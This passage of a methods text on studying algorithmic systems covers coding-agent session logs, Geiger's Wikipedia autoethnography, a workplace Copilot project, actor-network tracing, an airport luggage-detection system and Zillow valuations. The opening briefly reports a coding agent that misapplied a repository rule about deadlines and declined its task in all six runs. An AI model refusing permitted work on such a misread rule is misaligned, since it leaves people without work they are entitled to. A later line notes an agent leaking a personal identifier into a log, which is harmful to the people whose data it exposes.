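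The fifth case failed because the original task had depended on the date as well as the files, and Git had restored the files exactly but not the date. The repository had a rule that agents should put off inessential work when a deadline was near. The agent read the date from the computer's clock, which showed 19 October, so deadlines in the older files looked imminent and it declined the task in all six runs.

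### Choices the programmer never saw

In the second step of the procedure, programmers log the alternatives they reject. They can't log alternatives they never considered, and a coding agent makes many choices without asking. Suppose a researcher tells an agent to count the estates where "half the houses" are vacant or unfinished. The agent must read this as at least half, more than half or something else, and estate C counts under the first reading but not the second. The researcher may not learn there was a choice until somebody asks about estate C. Unlike conventional software, the agent interprets its instructions, much as the walkers in Oxford did, and the researcher may similarly say afterwards that the algorithm produced the number.

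*AssumptionMiner* (2026) defines an implicit assumption by three conditions: the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently on some input. "More than half" meets all three, since an alternative would change how the code handles estate C. The tool has the model list such assumptions as it writes the code, along with the lines each one affects and the alternatives. The result is close to a log of rejected options, although the model may well omit assumptions it fails to recognise. Researchers can also apply the third condition without the tool, by inventing cases where two readings of their prompt would give different results.

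*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that brings programmers back into decision-making. Its agent asks them about design choices, and together they keep an editable record that links each answer to a specification of how the code should behave. This would give a researcher an excellent log, but the programming it recorded would be unusual, because the tool deliberately adds friction to keep programmers engaged, whereas much of the appeal of coding agents is that people can stop thinking about such details.

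Even when the agent makes the small choices, programmers can still reflect on how they decided what to ask for, what to leave open, which output to check and when to accept it. The Subject's decision not to read the code was probably the most consequential choice in his project, and he could explain it well. But according to *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), coding agents let people finish tasks without comprehending the code. Such programmers can explain how they supervised the agent well but struggle to explain how the program gets from input to output. Kitchin's method was meant to explain how a programmer translates a task into exact steps. If an agent did this instead, the researcher has to read the code and the session log afterwards, much as an outsider would.

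### Whether records can replace memory

Memory alone is a weak basis for studying one's own programming. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, participants had to say whether each idea and sentence had come from them or the AI. They did worst when the work was mixed. If the idea came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly attributing the idea were 95% lower than when the participant had done both. Participants also overestimated how accurate they were. These figures may not carry over to code, but an engineer who reworks an agent's suggestion is in a similar position.

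People's sense of how well the work went is unreliable too. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that its follow-up experiment gave no reliable figure and probably underestimated the benefit, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The mistaken estimate matters more here than the slowdown, because a developer writing a first-person account would have repeated it in good faith. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their AI use in May, its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup. METR suspects that they had the earlier result in mind.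 If so, even honest self-reports depend partly on what people have read.

Prompts and session logs avoid some of these errors because they don't rely on memory. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains hundreds of thousands of sessions from GitHub's cloud agents, with the developer's request, the agent's steps and the outcome. Researchers could use it to check whether their own sessions are typical, which neither Davis and colleagues nor Hassanzadeh Aliabadi could establish from a single programmer. Earlier collections were less suitable. One was released without the prompts and the agents' output. Another covered only developers who installed a logging tool and saved its records, which favoured sessions that had gone well.

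Published accounts offer another comparison. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) applies qualitative coding to blog posts, technical write-ups and a recorded programming session by four well-known engineers: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. The analyst is more detached than someone studying their own work. But the four engineers were writing for an audience and had good reason to leave out dull or unsuccessful work. They had also started using agents before the more reliable models of late 2025, so their division of labour may already be out of date.

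Complete logs are hard to share. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi could not publish his transcripts because they contained personal records. Once, an agent removed a personal identifier from a file and then copied the identifier into the log entry describing the removal.

Even a complete log omits requests the programmer typed but deleted before sending, and any worry about a deadline that made them accept the first version that ran. It also doesn't show whether they read a change before approving it. A one-line note written at that moment could record this, if the programmer is honest.

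## Autoethnography of working alongside automated systems

Most people who work with automated systems learn what the software does by using it, not by writing it, and a few have turned years of such use into research. Stuart Geiger's 2017 study of Wikipedia is the fullest example. Geiger began editing the encyclopedia in 2004 and began studying it as an ethnographer in 2008. He spent thousands of hours on articles, discussions and policies, and he wrote and ran a bot, a program that edits pages automatically. He also helped other developers redesign their bots, interviewed newcomers and veterans, searched the project's archives and attended dozens of events. For three months he worked as an intern at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site.

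Because a reader can't check twelve years of experience, the researcher has to pick a few episodes, show what happened in them, and find out whether other people's experience was similar.

### Choosing an episode

Ethnographers often present their experience as vignettes, short narrative scenes from fieldwork. According to Schöneich's *On a Hot Day in the Field* (2021), the researcher first analyses the material and decides what to argue, then returns to the field notes for a scene that led to that insight. She warns that a story the researcher has been longing to tell since before the analysis was complete may turn out to be irrelevant.

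She also expects a vignette to serve as evidence, which is difficult if the researcher chose it to illustrate a conclusion, because readers don't know how many other scenes would have pointed the other way. Geiger addresses this by explaining his choices. The two processes he describes each take place hundreds of times a month, the episodes were representative of his own experience, and newcomers and veterans had told him similar stories. He also wanted two processes that differed. Speedy deletion is fast and always needs an administrator, while edit requests are slower and ordinary editors can settle most of them. These are good reasons, although the monthly figure shows only that the processes are common, not that they usually go as they did in his stories.

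In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) study their own experience as graduate students who felt like outsiders in AI research. Over six months they recorded 16 hours of discussion, separately labelled their notes by theme, and then assembled three vignettes that covered as many of the main themes as possible. In one, a data science assignment requires them to delete patients whose medical records are too far from the norm, including people like themselves. Because they chose the vignettes for coverage, the vignettes show the range of their experience but not how often any of it happens.

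### Rebuilding the episode and asking others

Wikipedia keeps a dated record of edits, and Geiger's account of a deleted article gives times to the minute. Such records are hard for outsiders to read. In *Trace Ethnography* (2016), Geiger recalls that as a master's student he could understand much of what was going on from the log of changes, while his adviser, David Ribes, who had not taken part in Wikipedia, found it practically illegible. They called their approach trace ethnography, in which the researcher learns to leave and read these records as members do, and then uses them as evidence. Geiger and Halfaker (2018), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, add that veterans know what is missing from the logs.

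Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, made both steps more formal. Ferreira was a machine learning engineer on the team he studied. The team was building software to sort by theme the more than 60,000 proposals citizens had posted on Brazil's national participation platform. He reconstructed 17 episodes from 43 documents, including code changes, notebooks and meeting notes. He then interviewed six people from the project, showed each three to five episodes, and asked them to confirm, complete or correct the accounts. Agreeing with a leading question did not count as confirmation.

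After merging some episodes, the team had 13. Interviews gave high support to three, medium support to three and low support to four, and did not cover the other three well enough to judge. A language model had proposed a medium rating for each of the three episodes with high support, and Ferreira raised it after narrowing the claims to what the interviews directly supported. Narrowing an overstated claim is reasonable, but it meant that Ferreira, the insider, made the final decision on how well his colleagues had confirmed his account.

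The interviews also revealed a disagreement that did not appear in the documents. The team sorted proposals using a vocabulary from the federal administration, and two people each said their own side had suggested it. One called it merely the best available, while the other valued it because its categories would be valid for any agency. An insider working from memory might easily have reported one version as the project's history.

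### The professor's edit request

Geiger's first vignette is about a professor who found some awkward phrases in the Wikipedia article about them. The facts were right. The professor knew enough to look up who had added the phrases, and enough to suspect that people shouldn't edit articles about themselves, but did not know what to do instead. Geiger replied with a long email explaining the procedure:

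1. Register an account that identifies its owner, because Wikipedians want people with a conflict of interest to declare it.
2. Go to the article's "talk" page, where editors discuss changes, and describe the problem and a suggested wording.
3. Put the words "request edit" in double curly brackets at the top of the message. This is a template, a short piece of code that the wiki replaces with a standard notice.
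4. Wait a few minutes for AnomieBot, which constantly scans new talk page messages for this text. It adds the request to a central list, with the date and whether the article is locked.
5. Wait for a volunteer who handles such requests to pick it from the list. The volunteer may make the change, tell the professor to make it, or explain why not.
6. The volunteer then replaces the template with one that records the decision, and AnomieBot moves the request to an archive.

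The message might have gone unread for weeks without the template, which would have added the professor's request to a queue that held 87 requests on 19 May 2015. Geiger thought a volunteer would probably agree to the change, and he hoped the professor would find the process as fascinating as he did, but the professor lost interest on hearing how much effort it would take.

The professor is a composite of several people who asked Geiger for help, and Geiger altered some details. This protects them, as he says in a note, but it makes the vignette weaker evidence of a particular event. The professor also never tried the procedure. The story shows that a capable person gave up after an explanation, and a shorter email might have had a different result.

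### Eight minutes in Hong Kong

The second vignette describes Geiger's own experience. On 9 August 2013 he was in an auditorium in Hong Kong for the opening of Wikimania, the annual conference for people active in Wikipedia and its sister projects. The speaker, Makoto Okamoto, had founded saveMLAK, a wiki that coordinated help after Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami. The English Wikipedia had no article about saveMLAK, so Geiger started one on his laptop.

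| Time | What happened | Template or tool | Rule | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:43 | A very short article appeared | Ordinary editing page | Editors may start an article and leave others to expand it | The creator |
| 9:46 | The article grew | Ordinary editing page | Anyone can edit | Another Wikipedian at the conference |
| 9:47 | A red notice nominated it for speedy deletion, and the creator got a standard message | The "db-web" template, added with Twinkle, a browser extension | Criterion A7: an article must credibly indicate why its subject matters | Another editor |
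| 9:48 | The article disappeared | Lists of nominated pages, compiled by software | "Four eyes": one editor nominates and an administrator decides | An administrator |
| 9:48 | The creator's objection failed to save, as the page was gone | The "hangon" template | The creator may object but may not remove the notice | The creator |
| After 9:48 | The creator asked for help | Twitter, with the conference hashtag | Any administrator may reverse a speedy deletion | The creator |
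| 9:51 | The article came back | An administrator's power to restore pages | The same | An administrator in the audience |

Geiger did not need to read the notice because he had seen it thousands of times and had helped rewrite a related one. He added the "hangon" template to tell administrators that he was still working on the page and to show, by using it correctly, that he was an experienced Wikipedian who deserved some leeway.

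When the page was deleted, the software showed him a link to recreate it. He knew not to click it, because another editor would probably have nominated the new version for deletion too, and an administrator might then have locked the page. Normally he would have written up his case for Deletion Review and waited in a queue. But hundreds of people in the hall could restore the article from their own accounts, so he posted a tweet. Afterwards, the administrator who had deleted the article maintained that the rules allowed it, but conceded that new pages perhaps deserved a longer grace period.

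### Why open code did not help

All the software in both stories, including AnomieBot, Twinkle and the wiki itself, was open source, and the rules were public. Geiger points out that this made little difference to him or to the professor, who would have been even more overwhelmed if someone had suggested reading AnomieBot's source code. Geiger could act because he knew which template to use, which link to avoid and who could reverse the decision. This need to know local customs is the kind of opacity he added to Burrell's three.

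The vignettes support a modest version of this claim well. The professor could have learned from the code that AnomieBot looks for a certain piece of text, but not that a volunteer would probably agree to the change. A newcomer could not have learned from the code for restoring a page that reposting the deleted article was a bad idea. In *New article about algorithmic systems in Wikipedia*, Geiger says he is a "huge fan" of efforts to open up secret systems and doesn't consider Wikipedia's barriers bad in themselves. He wants to know who can make use of openness, and admits that even he often finds the amount of it overwhelming.

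However, the saveMLAK story doesn't quite show that expertise makes the difference. Geiger used the right template but was still too late to prevent the deletion, and the article came back within minutes because he was sitting among administrators. A veteran at home would have known about Deletion Review but might have had to wait much longer. Newcomers therefore lack contacts as well as knowledge, and better instructions would only help with the knowledge. Geiger's contacts also make the episode less typical than he suggests, because the deletion was routine but few people can appeal to a hall full of administrators.

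Neither vignette follows a newcomer who tries to use the system and fails. For that comparison, Geiger relies on his interviews and on years of helping people learn to edit, an overwhelming majority of whom eventually gave up. He also cites statistical studies of newcomers with similar findings.

### What a veteran may miss

Geiger's first reaction to the professor's lack of interest was to lecture on why the process worked as it did. Then he wondered why he had absorbed its values so thoroughly. In the 2016 essay, he admits that he used to be frustrated with newcomers who could not signal their intentions properly, and that he can now defend the deletion process on moral grounds, as other Wikipedians do.

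He is candid, which helps, but he can't report what he has stopped noticing. He lists good reasons for each step, and knowing the reason for every step makes it hard to see that there are too many. He had also helped redesign the deletion process slightly, so he was partly judging his own work. A newcomer's diary of the same week would have usefully complemented his account, especially if the newcomer had given up halfway.

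Other Wikipedians have investigated how their colleagues treat new articles. *Newbie treatment at Criteria for speedy deletion/Decltype* describes an article on the Swedish writer Lennart Hellsing that cited the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. An editor nominated it for deletion under A7 within a minute of its creation, then changed his mind a few minutes later. The Wikipedian who wrote the page asked him why, and he replied that a large number of Google hits might be an indicator. Geiger reports what the administrator who deleted saveMLAK said afterwards, but not why an editor had nominated it. Geiger could see only the notice from the auditorium, and the editor may have had a hundred new pages to check that morning.

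A veteran's knowledge also goes out of date. By 2024, a reviewer following Wikipedia's new pages patrol guidance would wait at least an hour before nominating most new articles for deletion, and an administrator following the criteria for speedy deletion would not delete a page that looked incomplete too soon after its creation. Under this guidance, the saveMLAK article should have survived the keynote. But somebody would have to repeat Geiger's fieldwork to find out whether reviewers actually wait.

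### A chatbot for the staff development fund

Unlike Wikipedia's volunteers, who build many of their own bots and discuss them in public, most employees have to work with software their organisation has bought. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a university project in which the first author, Lee, wanted colleagues without technical skills to be able to ask questions about the Staff Development Fund in ordinary language, using Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a language model. Lee worked from field notes on events and emotional reactions, and from old emails that helped to reconstruct what had happened.

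The first obstacle was the size of the fund's transaction log, which would grow by more than 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, too much for the model to take in at once. Lee wrote a Python script that joined and summarised the raw data, and gave Copilot the resulting short reports. This let the project continue, but it presumably limited what people could ask. If a report contains only each department's total, for example, Copilot can't identify who went to a particular conference.

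Lee found the politics harder than the programming. Colleagues had unspoken fears about losing their jobs, and Lee tried to reassure them that the tool would help with their work rather than replace them. On an earlier project, a manager who was the local IT expert had suggested connecting Lee's solution to a centrally managed system. Lee saw this as an attempt to bog the work down in bureaucracy and declined. The manager later questioned Lee's job title in public. A senior leader then demanded that the initiative cost nothing and go through a central approval process. Bureaucracy blocked progress for months until a senior academic stepped in. Lee eventually took the project to academics in other faculties and a research centre.

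Lee and colleagues call this effort invisible labour, meaning work that a system depends on but that nobody records, and argue that it is a central part of making generative AI useful. They also see a drawback in Lee's developing the script in private, which made it "shadow IT" (software that operates outside the organisation's official controls) and hid the effort from the people who might have learned from it.

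Lee makes a good case that someone had to do this work, but the account is much less reliable about why the managers acted as they did. Lee carefully writes of what "I perceived", but readers hear only Lee's side. The manager might say that a central system should replace a private script for processing staff funding records. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem of shadow IT, yet interpret the manager's suggestion as protecting territory. They also don't report how often the non-technical team used the chatbot or whether its answers were right, so "functional" in the title means mainly that Lee got it to work.

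Their method calls for dialogue with people other than the researcher, but the paper describes no interview with the manager or the staff who were supposed to benefit. Showing colleagues the episodes, as Ferreira did, might have been impossible during such a quarrel. One conversation with a member of the non-technical team would have been easier to arrange, though, and could have answered the question about use.

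### Criticising one's own employer

Geiger could criticise Wikipedia fairly freely because he was a volunteer, some Wikipedians he had met were fierce critics of the deletion process, and his earlier paid work for the Wikimedia Foundation had ended in 2012. Lee had to write about people with power over the project. Lee changed or removed colleagues' names and specific roles, but the paper gives Lee's own name and affiliation, so people who knew the project could probably recognise the manager. The manager has no comparable way to reply. Lee and colleagues also discuss the personal risk to the researcher, who has to weigh it against the benefit of publishing.

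Insiders have found several ways to reduce this risk, each with a drawback. Raman and colleagues tell their stories in a collective voice, which makes it harder to connect a criticism with one of the three but also prevents readers from telling who experienced what. For *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), an employee interviewed colleagues at a software organisation about their use of AI, and did not decide to publish until after collecting the data. The employer reviewed and authorised publication, and the paper reports totals and paraphrases instead of quotations. It acknowledges that people may have answered differently because a colleague was asking, particularly about company policy and data handling.

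In *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), Jarvers, the AI governance officer of a small start-up, studied how its developers responded to the European Union's AI Act. An external researcher helped run the central workshop, and Papakyriakopoulos, who did not work for the company, reviewed the research design every week. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos say that their research aims did not conflict with the company's interests, which is probably true and helps to explain why the chief technology officer approved the study. An employee who wanted to examine a decision the company regretted would have found it harder to get approval.

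*Regulating Reality* (2025), written by an employee of a non-profit about one of the organisation's own AI governance efforts, argues that being close to the work gives a researcher more detail to criticise and does not prevent criticism. This can be true, and participants may well speak more openly to a fellow practitioner. But an author's assurance of independence is weak evidence of it, and readers can judge better by checking whether the study includes a finding the employer would have preferred to leave out.

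### What an interviewer would have missed

If an interviewer had asked Geiger about Wikipedia's bots a year later, he might have said that administrators delete articles too quickly. He probably would not have mentioned that he avoided a link or used a template partly to look competent, because veterans make such choices in seconds and take them for granted. Interviewees also can't describe software they have never noticed, and some bot developers told Geiger that their programs worked so smoothly that other Wikipedians might not know they existed.

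Lee's case is different because Lee knew what was going on and had reasons to keep quiet about it. An interviewer sent by the university during the project might have learned that Copilot now worked with the fund's data, but nothing about the private script or the argument over the job title.

But people will discuss some hidden work with a stranger. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interview transcripts that Anthropic had collected with an AI interviewer, covering more workplaces than any single insider could have compared. They describe how generative AI makes it harder for colleagues to tell, for instance, how much effort went into a piece of work or whether its author was unsure about it.

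An interviewer could also have spoken to the people whom the insiders described only from their own point of view. The editor who nominated saveMLAK could have explained how a new article looks to someone checking hundreds of them, and the manager at Lee's university could have explained what was wrong with the script.

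## Tracing code, data, interfaces and institutions together

Geiger could work out most of what happened to his article because the template, the browser extension, the rule and the edits were all public. The communication scholar Mike Ananny calls such combinations "networked information algorithms" in his 2016 article *Toward an Ethics of Algorithms*. He defines these as assemblages of code, practices and norms within an institution, with the power to create, sustain and give meaning to relationships among people and data. They run partly without human direction, and outsiders can observe very little of them.

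A list of "related items" in an online shop illustrates each part of the definition. The code calculates which items to list. The practices include how staff label new products and handle complaints, and the norms include what they consider a good match. The institution matters because a library could use the same code for a quite different purpose. The list gives meaning to a relationship because customers who see two items together usually assume there is a reason. Nobody at the shop approves each pairing, so staff may not know about a bad one until somebody complains.

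### Three questions about a list of apps

Ananny asks whom an algorithmic system brings together as a group, how it determines what is similar or probable, and how it affects the timing of people's actions. All three questions apply to a case he encountered in 2011. Boing Boing's *Why does Android marketplace link apps for gay men and apps for sex offenders?* (2011) quotes his article in *The Atlantic* about installing Grindr, an app for meeting gay men, on his Android phone. The first app in a list of "related" and "relevant" apps was Sex Offender Search, a free app that helped parents find out about sex offenders living nearby.

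The list grouped men interested in Grindr with people afraid of sex offenders, though nobody had chosen to join such a group. Xtra Magazine's *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders* describes how this might affect a man who is still exploring his identity. He might get a little angry and install Grindr anyway, panic at the thought that someone was tracking him, or decide that an objective algorithm must have found some truth in the link. The article also describes a hypothetical person who downloads Sex Offender Search and finds Grindr on its list. These reactions are imagined, so a researcher would have to interview people who saw the list to learn how they actually reacted.

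Nobody outside Google could say why the system had linked the two apps as similar. They might have shared a category, words in their descriptions, the use of a phone's location, or customers. The right fix depends on the reason. Staff could quickly correct a badly chosen category, but a link based on shared customers would probably return as people kept downloading both apps. Ananny inferred that an algorithm had made the link, since an editor was unlikely to have done so. As Eticas Foundation points out, he could not verify the reason because Google kept its algorithms secret.

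The timing is easier to analyse. The list appeared just as people were deciding whether to install Grindr, and Ananny wondered how many people it had deterred. The same pairing in an annual report for app developers might have offended its readers but would hardly have changed anyone's decision. By asking about these effects, Ananny could therefore identify who might be harmed, and when, without access to the code, but he could not determine what caused the pairing.

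### From a list of components to a trace

Kitchin's socio-technical assemblage includes hardware, code, data and interfaces, as well as the forms of knowledge, laws, institutions, markets and finance that surround an algorithm. He borrows Geiger's comparison of studying an algorithm alone to studying a law without looking at the debate that led to it, the courts, the police or the way lawyers work.

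Kitchin explains what to list and what to collect, but he gives no procedure for tracing changes and no rule for where to stop. A workable version needs both:

1. List the components, including who pays for the system and who can refuse a change.
2. Collect documents for each one. Tenders and contracts show what the buyer asked for, standards and laws show what the builders had to respect, and dated screenshots show what users saw. Design diagrams and old versions of the code show how the parts fitted together. Kitchin also recommends the biographies of the main people and the histories of their projects.
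3. Pick a change in one component and find out what else people had to change because of it. Note the evidence for each link, because two things that changed in the same month may have nothing to do with each other.
4. State where the tracing stopped and why. A researcher who found no further effects has learned something about the system, whereas one whom the company turned away has learned mainly about the company.

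The practice of following people and things together comes from actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s. Callon's best-known study, from 1986, is about three marine biologists who wanted to restore the scallop stocks in St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. In Japan they had learned of a technique in which scallop larvae attach to collectors and grow there, safe from predators. To use it in Brittany, they needed larvae that would attach, fishermen who would leave the young scallops alone and colleagues who would accept the results. Callon uses the term "enrolment" for when others take on the roles a plan gives them. At first, some larvae attached and the fishermen's representatives supported the plan. Later, larvae failed to attach, and fishermen raided the protected area. Callon describes the larvae and the fishermen in the same terms because either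 could ruin the project, and critics have objected to this equal treatment of people and things ever since.

Kavanagh, McGarraghy and Kelly (2015), in *Ethnography in and around an Algorithm*, apply the theory to software, treating an algorithm as the temporary effect of many things working together, so its boundary can shift. In practice, a fieldworker can use this idea to ask what each component has to do for the plan to succeed, and whether it does so.

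### A system for noticing abandoned luggage

Neyland (2019), in *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm*, followed a three-year project to build a video surveillance system for airports and railway stations. The European Union paid €2.8 million. Computer scientists at a British and a Polish university designed the system, a large technology firm took part, and a Spanish consultancy managed the project. A state railway and a company with two city airports provided sites to develop and test the system.

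The funding bid promised that the system would be "ethical" in three ways. Security staff would see only relevant footage, software would delete the rest (perhaps 95% of it), and nobody would have to develop new algorithms or surveillance networks. The coordinator invited Neyland to oversee the ethics, and Neyland proposed also to study the system's development as an ethnographer and set up an ethics board of outsiders. This gave him unusually good access to the partners, but also made him part of what he was tracing, and the project's grant helped fund his research.

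Much of the early work took place in meetings, where one of the computer scientists used a laptop to edit a projected diagram of the system as people talked. The computer scientists always made the first proposal, and the airport and railway companies accepted it or asked for adjustments. Neyland attributes this partly to the computer scientists' more than ten years of experience and partly to everyone treating the meetings as technical.

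In the agreed design, footage went from the existing cameras to a component that evened out differences between them, and then to the detection software. This passed relevant images to an operator's screen and sent everything else to a privacy component, which stored it briefly before deleting it. The rule for abandoned luggage was simple:

- IF an object in the chosen area has the shape of luggage,
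- and it is separate from any object with the shape of a person,
- and the two are more than a set distance apart, such as 10 metres,
- and they stay apart for more than a set time, such as a minute,
- THEN send the operator an alert.

The universities already had code for such rules, so the computer scientists at first spoke of "dropping in" the algorithms. Neyland calls this wildly over-optimistic, because such rules are useless until software can find people and luggage in the footage. The team mapped the empty building so that the software could ignore walls and other fixed features. They then modelled the outlines of people, suitcases, cleaners' trolleys and signposts. The software compared whatever remained in the picture with these models, drew a rectangle around each object, and tracked its direction and speed.

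The computer scientists wanted "elegant" solutions, meaning accurate enough without much computing power. They joked about rebuilding the airport with higher ceilings, uniform lighting and narrow passages to make classification easier. In *Democratic Algorithms*, the study of a broadcaster's system mentioned earlier, the technical parts and the practices around them have to adapt to each other. At the airport, the budget ruled out changing the building, so most of the changes had to be made to the software.

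Several of the team's decisions make sense only when traced across components:

| Constraint or change | Response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras differed in age, quality and frame rate | The team added a component to even out the footage | Detection depended on one more component |
| Airports wanted passengers to move quickly towards the shops | The team ruled out recognising faces, irises or ways of walking | The software classified shapes instead of identifying individuals |
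| Operators wanted to know who had left a bag and where that person went | The team added software to reconstruct routes | The privacy component had to keep footage for longer |
| A shopfront and a security entrance changed | Someone had to update the map of the building | Work that the team had hoped to do once became maintenance |
| Rectangles were too crude to show a person and a bag separating | The software traced their outlines pixel by pixel | The rule for luggage needed a more precise method than the other rules |

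The operators' request had the clearest ethical consequence. It was reasonable, because a picture of an unattended bag is little use to a guard who doesn't know whose it is. But meeting it meant keeping everyone's footage long enough to reconstruct a route, and the team expected to do most reconstructions within 24 hours of an incident. The computer scientists still expected to delete about 95% of the data, but that figure is a poor measure of how closely an operator can follow a passenger through a station before the footage is deleted.

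Later in the project, the funders wanted to see results, and the system had to work in front of an audience. Neyland reproduces images in which the software combined a person and a bag into a single piece of luggage, separated a bag from the person it belonged to, and classified a wall as luggage. The deletion software had also repeatedly left stray frames behind.

In one image, the software classified a person's head as a whole person. Because this "person" was so small, the software calculated that they were far away, inside an area the team had designated as forbidden for the demonstration. The rule against entering forbidden areas was sensible, but the classification error led the software to apply it wrongly.

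Neyland uses such evidence to reject the idea that an algorithm holds power by itself, because that idea leaves out the cameras, the software, the operators and the work of making them fit together. The argument is convincing for the luggage system, but less so for a system that has worked reliably for years, where staff may accept a result without checking it and the person affected has no practical way to challenge it. Studying an unfinished project is the best way to see how the components depend on one another, but it reveals little about what happens once everyone takes the system for granted.

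### A map of automated house valuation

In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) maps software that estimates what houses are worth. Johnson wrote this part for university teachers of real estate and did no fieldwork for it. The map links people, the structures of the property industry, AI models and the valuations. A dotted line around them represents a boundary that outside influences can cross.

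Johnson wants students to examine the arrows as closely as the components. The arrow between people and valuations might stand for a website that is easy or hard to use. The arrow between the industry and valuations might be stronger in one direction because of an imbalance of power.

The main example is the "Zestimate", which the American property website Zillow introduced in 2006. Students first write down what the model is meant to estimate (the likely sale price) and which measurable things stand in for it, such as earlier sales, floor area and the number of bedrooms. They then list weaknesses in the data and the people affected. Homeowners can correct the details of their own houses, for instance, so some people with an interest in a high estimate also supply data for it.

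Estimates can also influence the market. A seller may base the asking price on an estimate, a buyer may accept that price, and the sale then becomes data for later estimates. Johnson calls this co-construction and, unlike the actor-network theorists, makes clear that it does not imply that models have agency of their own.

The map shows that such a loop could exist but not how strong it is, so two streets with the same map could have very different prices. Suppose that houses on both streets would sell for $400,000 if nobody saw an estimate, and that the software always estimates 10% more than the last sale, starting at $440,000. If buyers and sellers on one street give the estimate a quarter of the weight when they agree on a price, the first house sells for $410,000 (0.75 × $400,000 + 0.25 × $440,000) and later prices level off just below $414,000. If those on the other street give it nine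 tenths of the weight, the first house sells for $436,000 and prices climb towards $4 million.

Researchers could gauge how much Zillow's estimates affect asking prices by finding a date when Zillow changed its software. They would then compare the asking prices of houses whose estimates jumped with those of similar houses whose estimates hardly moved. Without a test like this, the link drawn on the map between estimates and asking prices is only a hypothesis.

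Johnson attributes Zillow's financial losses to systematic overestimates. An overestimate on a website costs the company little until someone acts on it, but Zillow had also started buying houses itself. In 2021 it announced that it would close that business after paying too much for many of the houses. A map meant to explain the losses therefore has to include the home-buying business, though a map meant to explain a homeowner's asking price could leave it out.

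### Causes, blame and the edge of the map

If a researcher assumes that everything affects everything else, they can blame a false alert on almost anything. Without the European grant, for example, there would have been no luggage system and no alert about a head in a forbidden area. But the grant doesn't explain why the software failed on this image and worked on others, since it paid for the system in both cases. Better candidates are the model that accepted a head as a person, the calculation of distance from size, and the position of the forbidden area. The team could test each one by changing it and rerunning the same footage.

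This suggests that the researcher should set the boundary by stating a specific question and including a component if changing it would change the answer. For example, the operators' wish to follow passengers belongs in an explanation of why the system stored footage for longer, but not in an explanation of the head.

One weakness of the rule is that a researcher has to look outside the boundary to know that nothing there matters. Someone who studied only the software would never have guessed that the airport's shops had influenced the choice of method. It therefore helps to check one step beyond the provisional boundary in each direction. People can also disagree about which question to ask. The project's engineers might ask why the software missed a bag, while a passenger might ask why the station needs such a system at all, and these questions lead to very different maps.

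Finding a cause doesn't settle who is responsible. Johnson rightly places accountability "squarely with us", because people design AI models, choose their data and decide how to use them. But "us" includes both the company that sells a valuation tool and the tenant who has never heard of it.

A case that Johnson describes is more helpful. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, alleging that it enabled landlords to coordinate their prices. Proposed settlements involving RealPage and the property companies Greystar and LivCor were meant to restrict how the companies used and shared competitively sensitive data. The government identified one connection that particular companies could change, and didn't have to explain the whole rental market to do so.

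Researchers can collect evidence about who is responsible for a problem by recording who could have changed each component, who knew about the problem and whose job it was to act. In the luggage project, the computer scientists controlled the design, the transport companies could reject it, and the funders could demand results. An ethics board that can stop a project bears more responsibility for it than one that can only comment.

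Descriptions that treat people and machines alike can obscure the differences between them. Kavanagh and colleagues mention a venture capital firm that appointed an algorithm to its board of directors. The algorithm could affect an investment, but nobody could question it about its motives or sue it for negligence.

### When a description is complete

In his 1991 essay *Technology is society made durable*, Latour argued that the explanation of a case emerges once its description is saturated, meaning that it covers all the relevant people and things and the ways they affected one another. If readers still want an explanation, in his view, the researcher should describe more. He rejected the usual practice of describing a case first and then explaining it with something outside it, such as "society" or "power".

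This approach works well for the storage of footage in the luggage project. Once a reader knows what operators wanted and how the route software met that need, the phrase "surveillance culture" adds very little. The approach also discourages researchers from assuming in advance that commercial greed or technical logic explains everything.

But Latour gives no clear test of saturation. Neyland could have gone on to study the camera manufacturers, the drafting of the European research programme or the history of airport shopping, and would probably have found something relevant each time. Participants and researchers may also disagree about whether an account is adequate. Kavanagh and colleagues quote Jay Labinger, a scientist who had long discussions with ethnographers of laboratories and found that their picture of science nearly always differed radically from his.

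A long description can also fail to separate what mattered from what was merely present. The street where buyers gave the estimate a quarter of the weight and the street where they gave it nine tenths would have similar websites, sellers and sales records, so even a thorough account of both could miss that difference in weight. Researchers have to compare cases or change something in the setting to find it.

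Harry Collins and Steven Yearley made another objection in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). Callon could describe what the scallops did only by relying on what biologists knew about scallops, so treating them as actors gave him no independent knowledge of them. Similarly, a sociologist who can't test the computer scientists' diagnosis has to rely on it to explain why software classified a wall as luggage. The explanation can still be useful, but the sociologist should say whose diagnosis it is.

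A fuller description may still be worth having for political reasons. In *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, Jaton and Vinck (2022) draw on Latour's later political writings to argue that the standard definition of an algorithm, a computerised method of solving problems, is so thin that it makes algorithms harder to govern. The luggage system supports their point, since many travellers would have an opinion about how long a railway keeps film of them, while few could have one about a method of solving problems.

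### Seeing a system and understanding it

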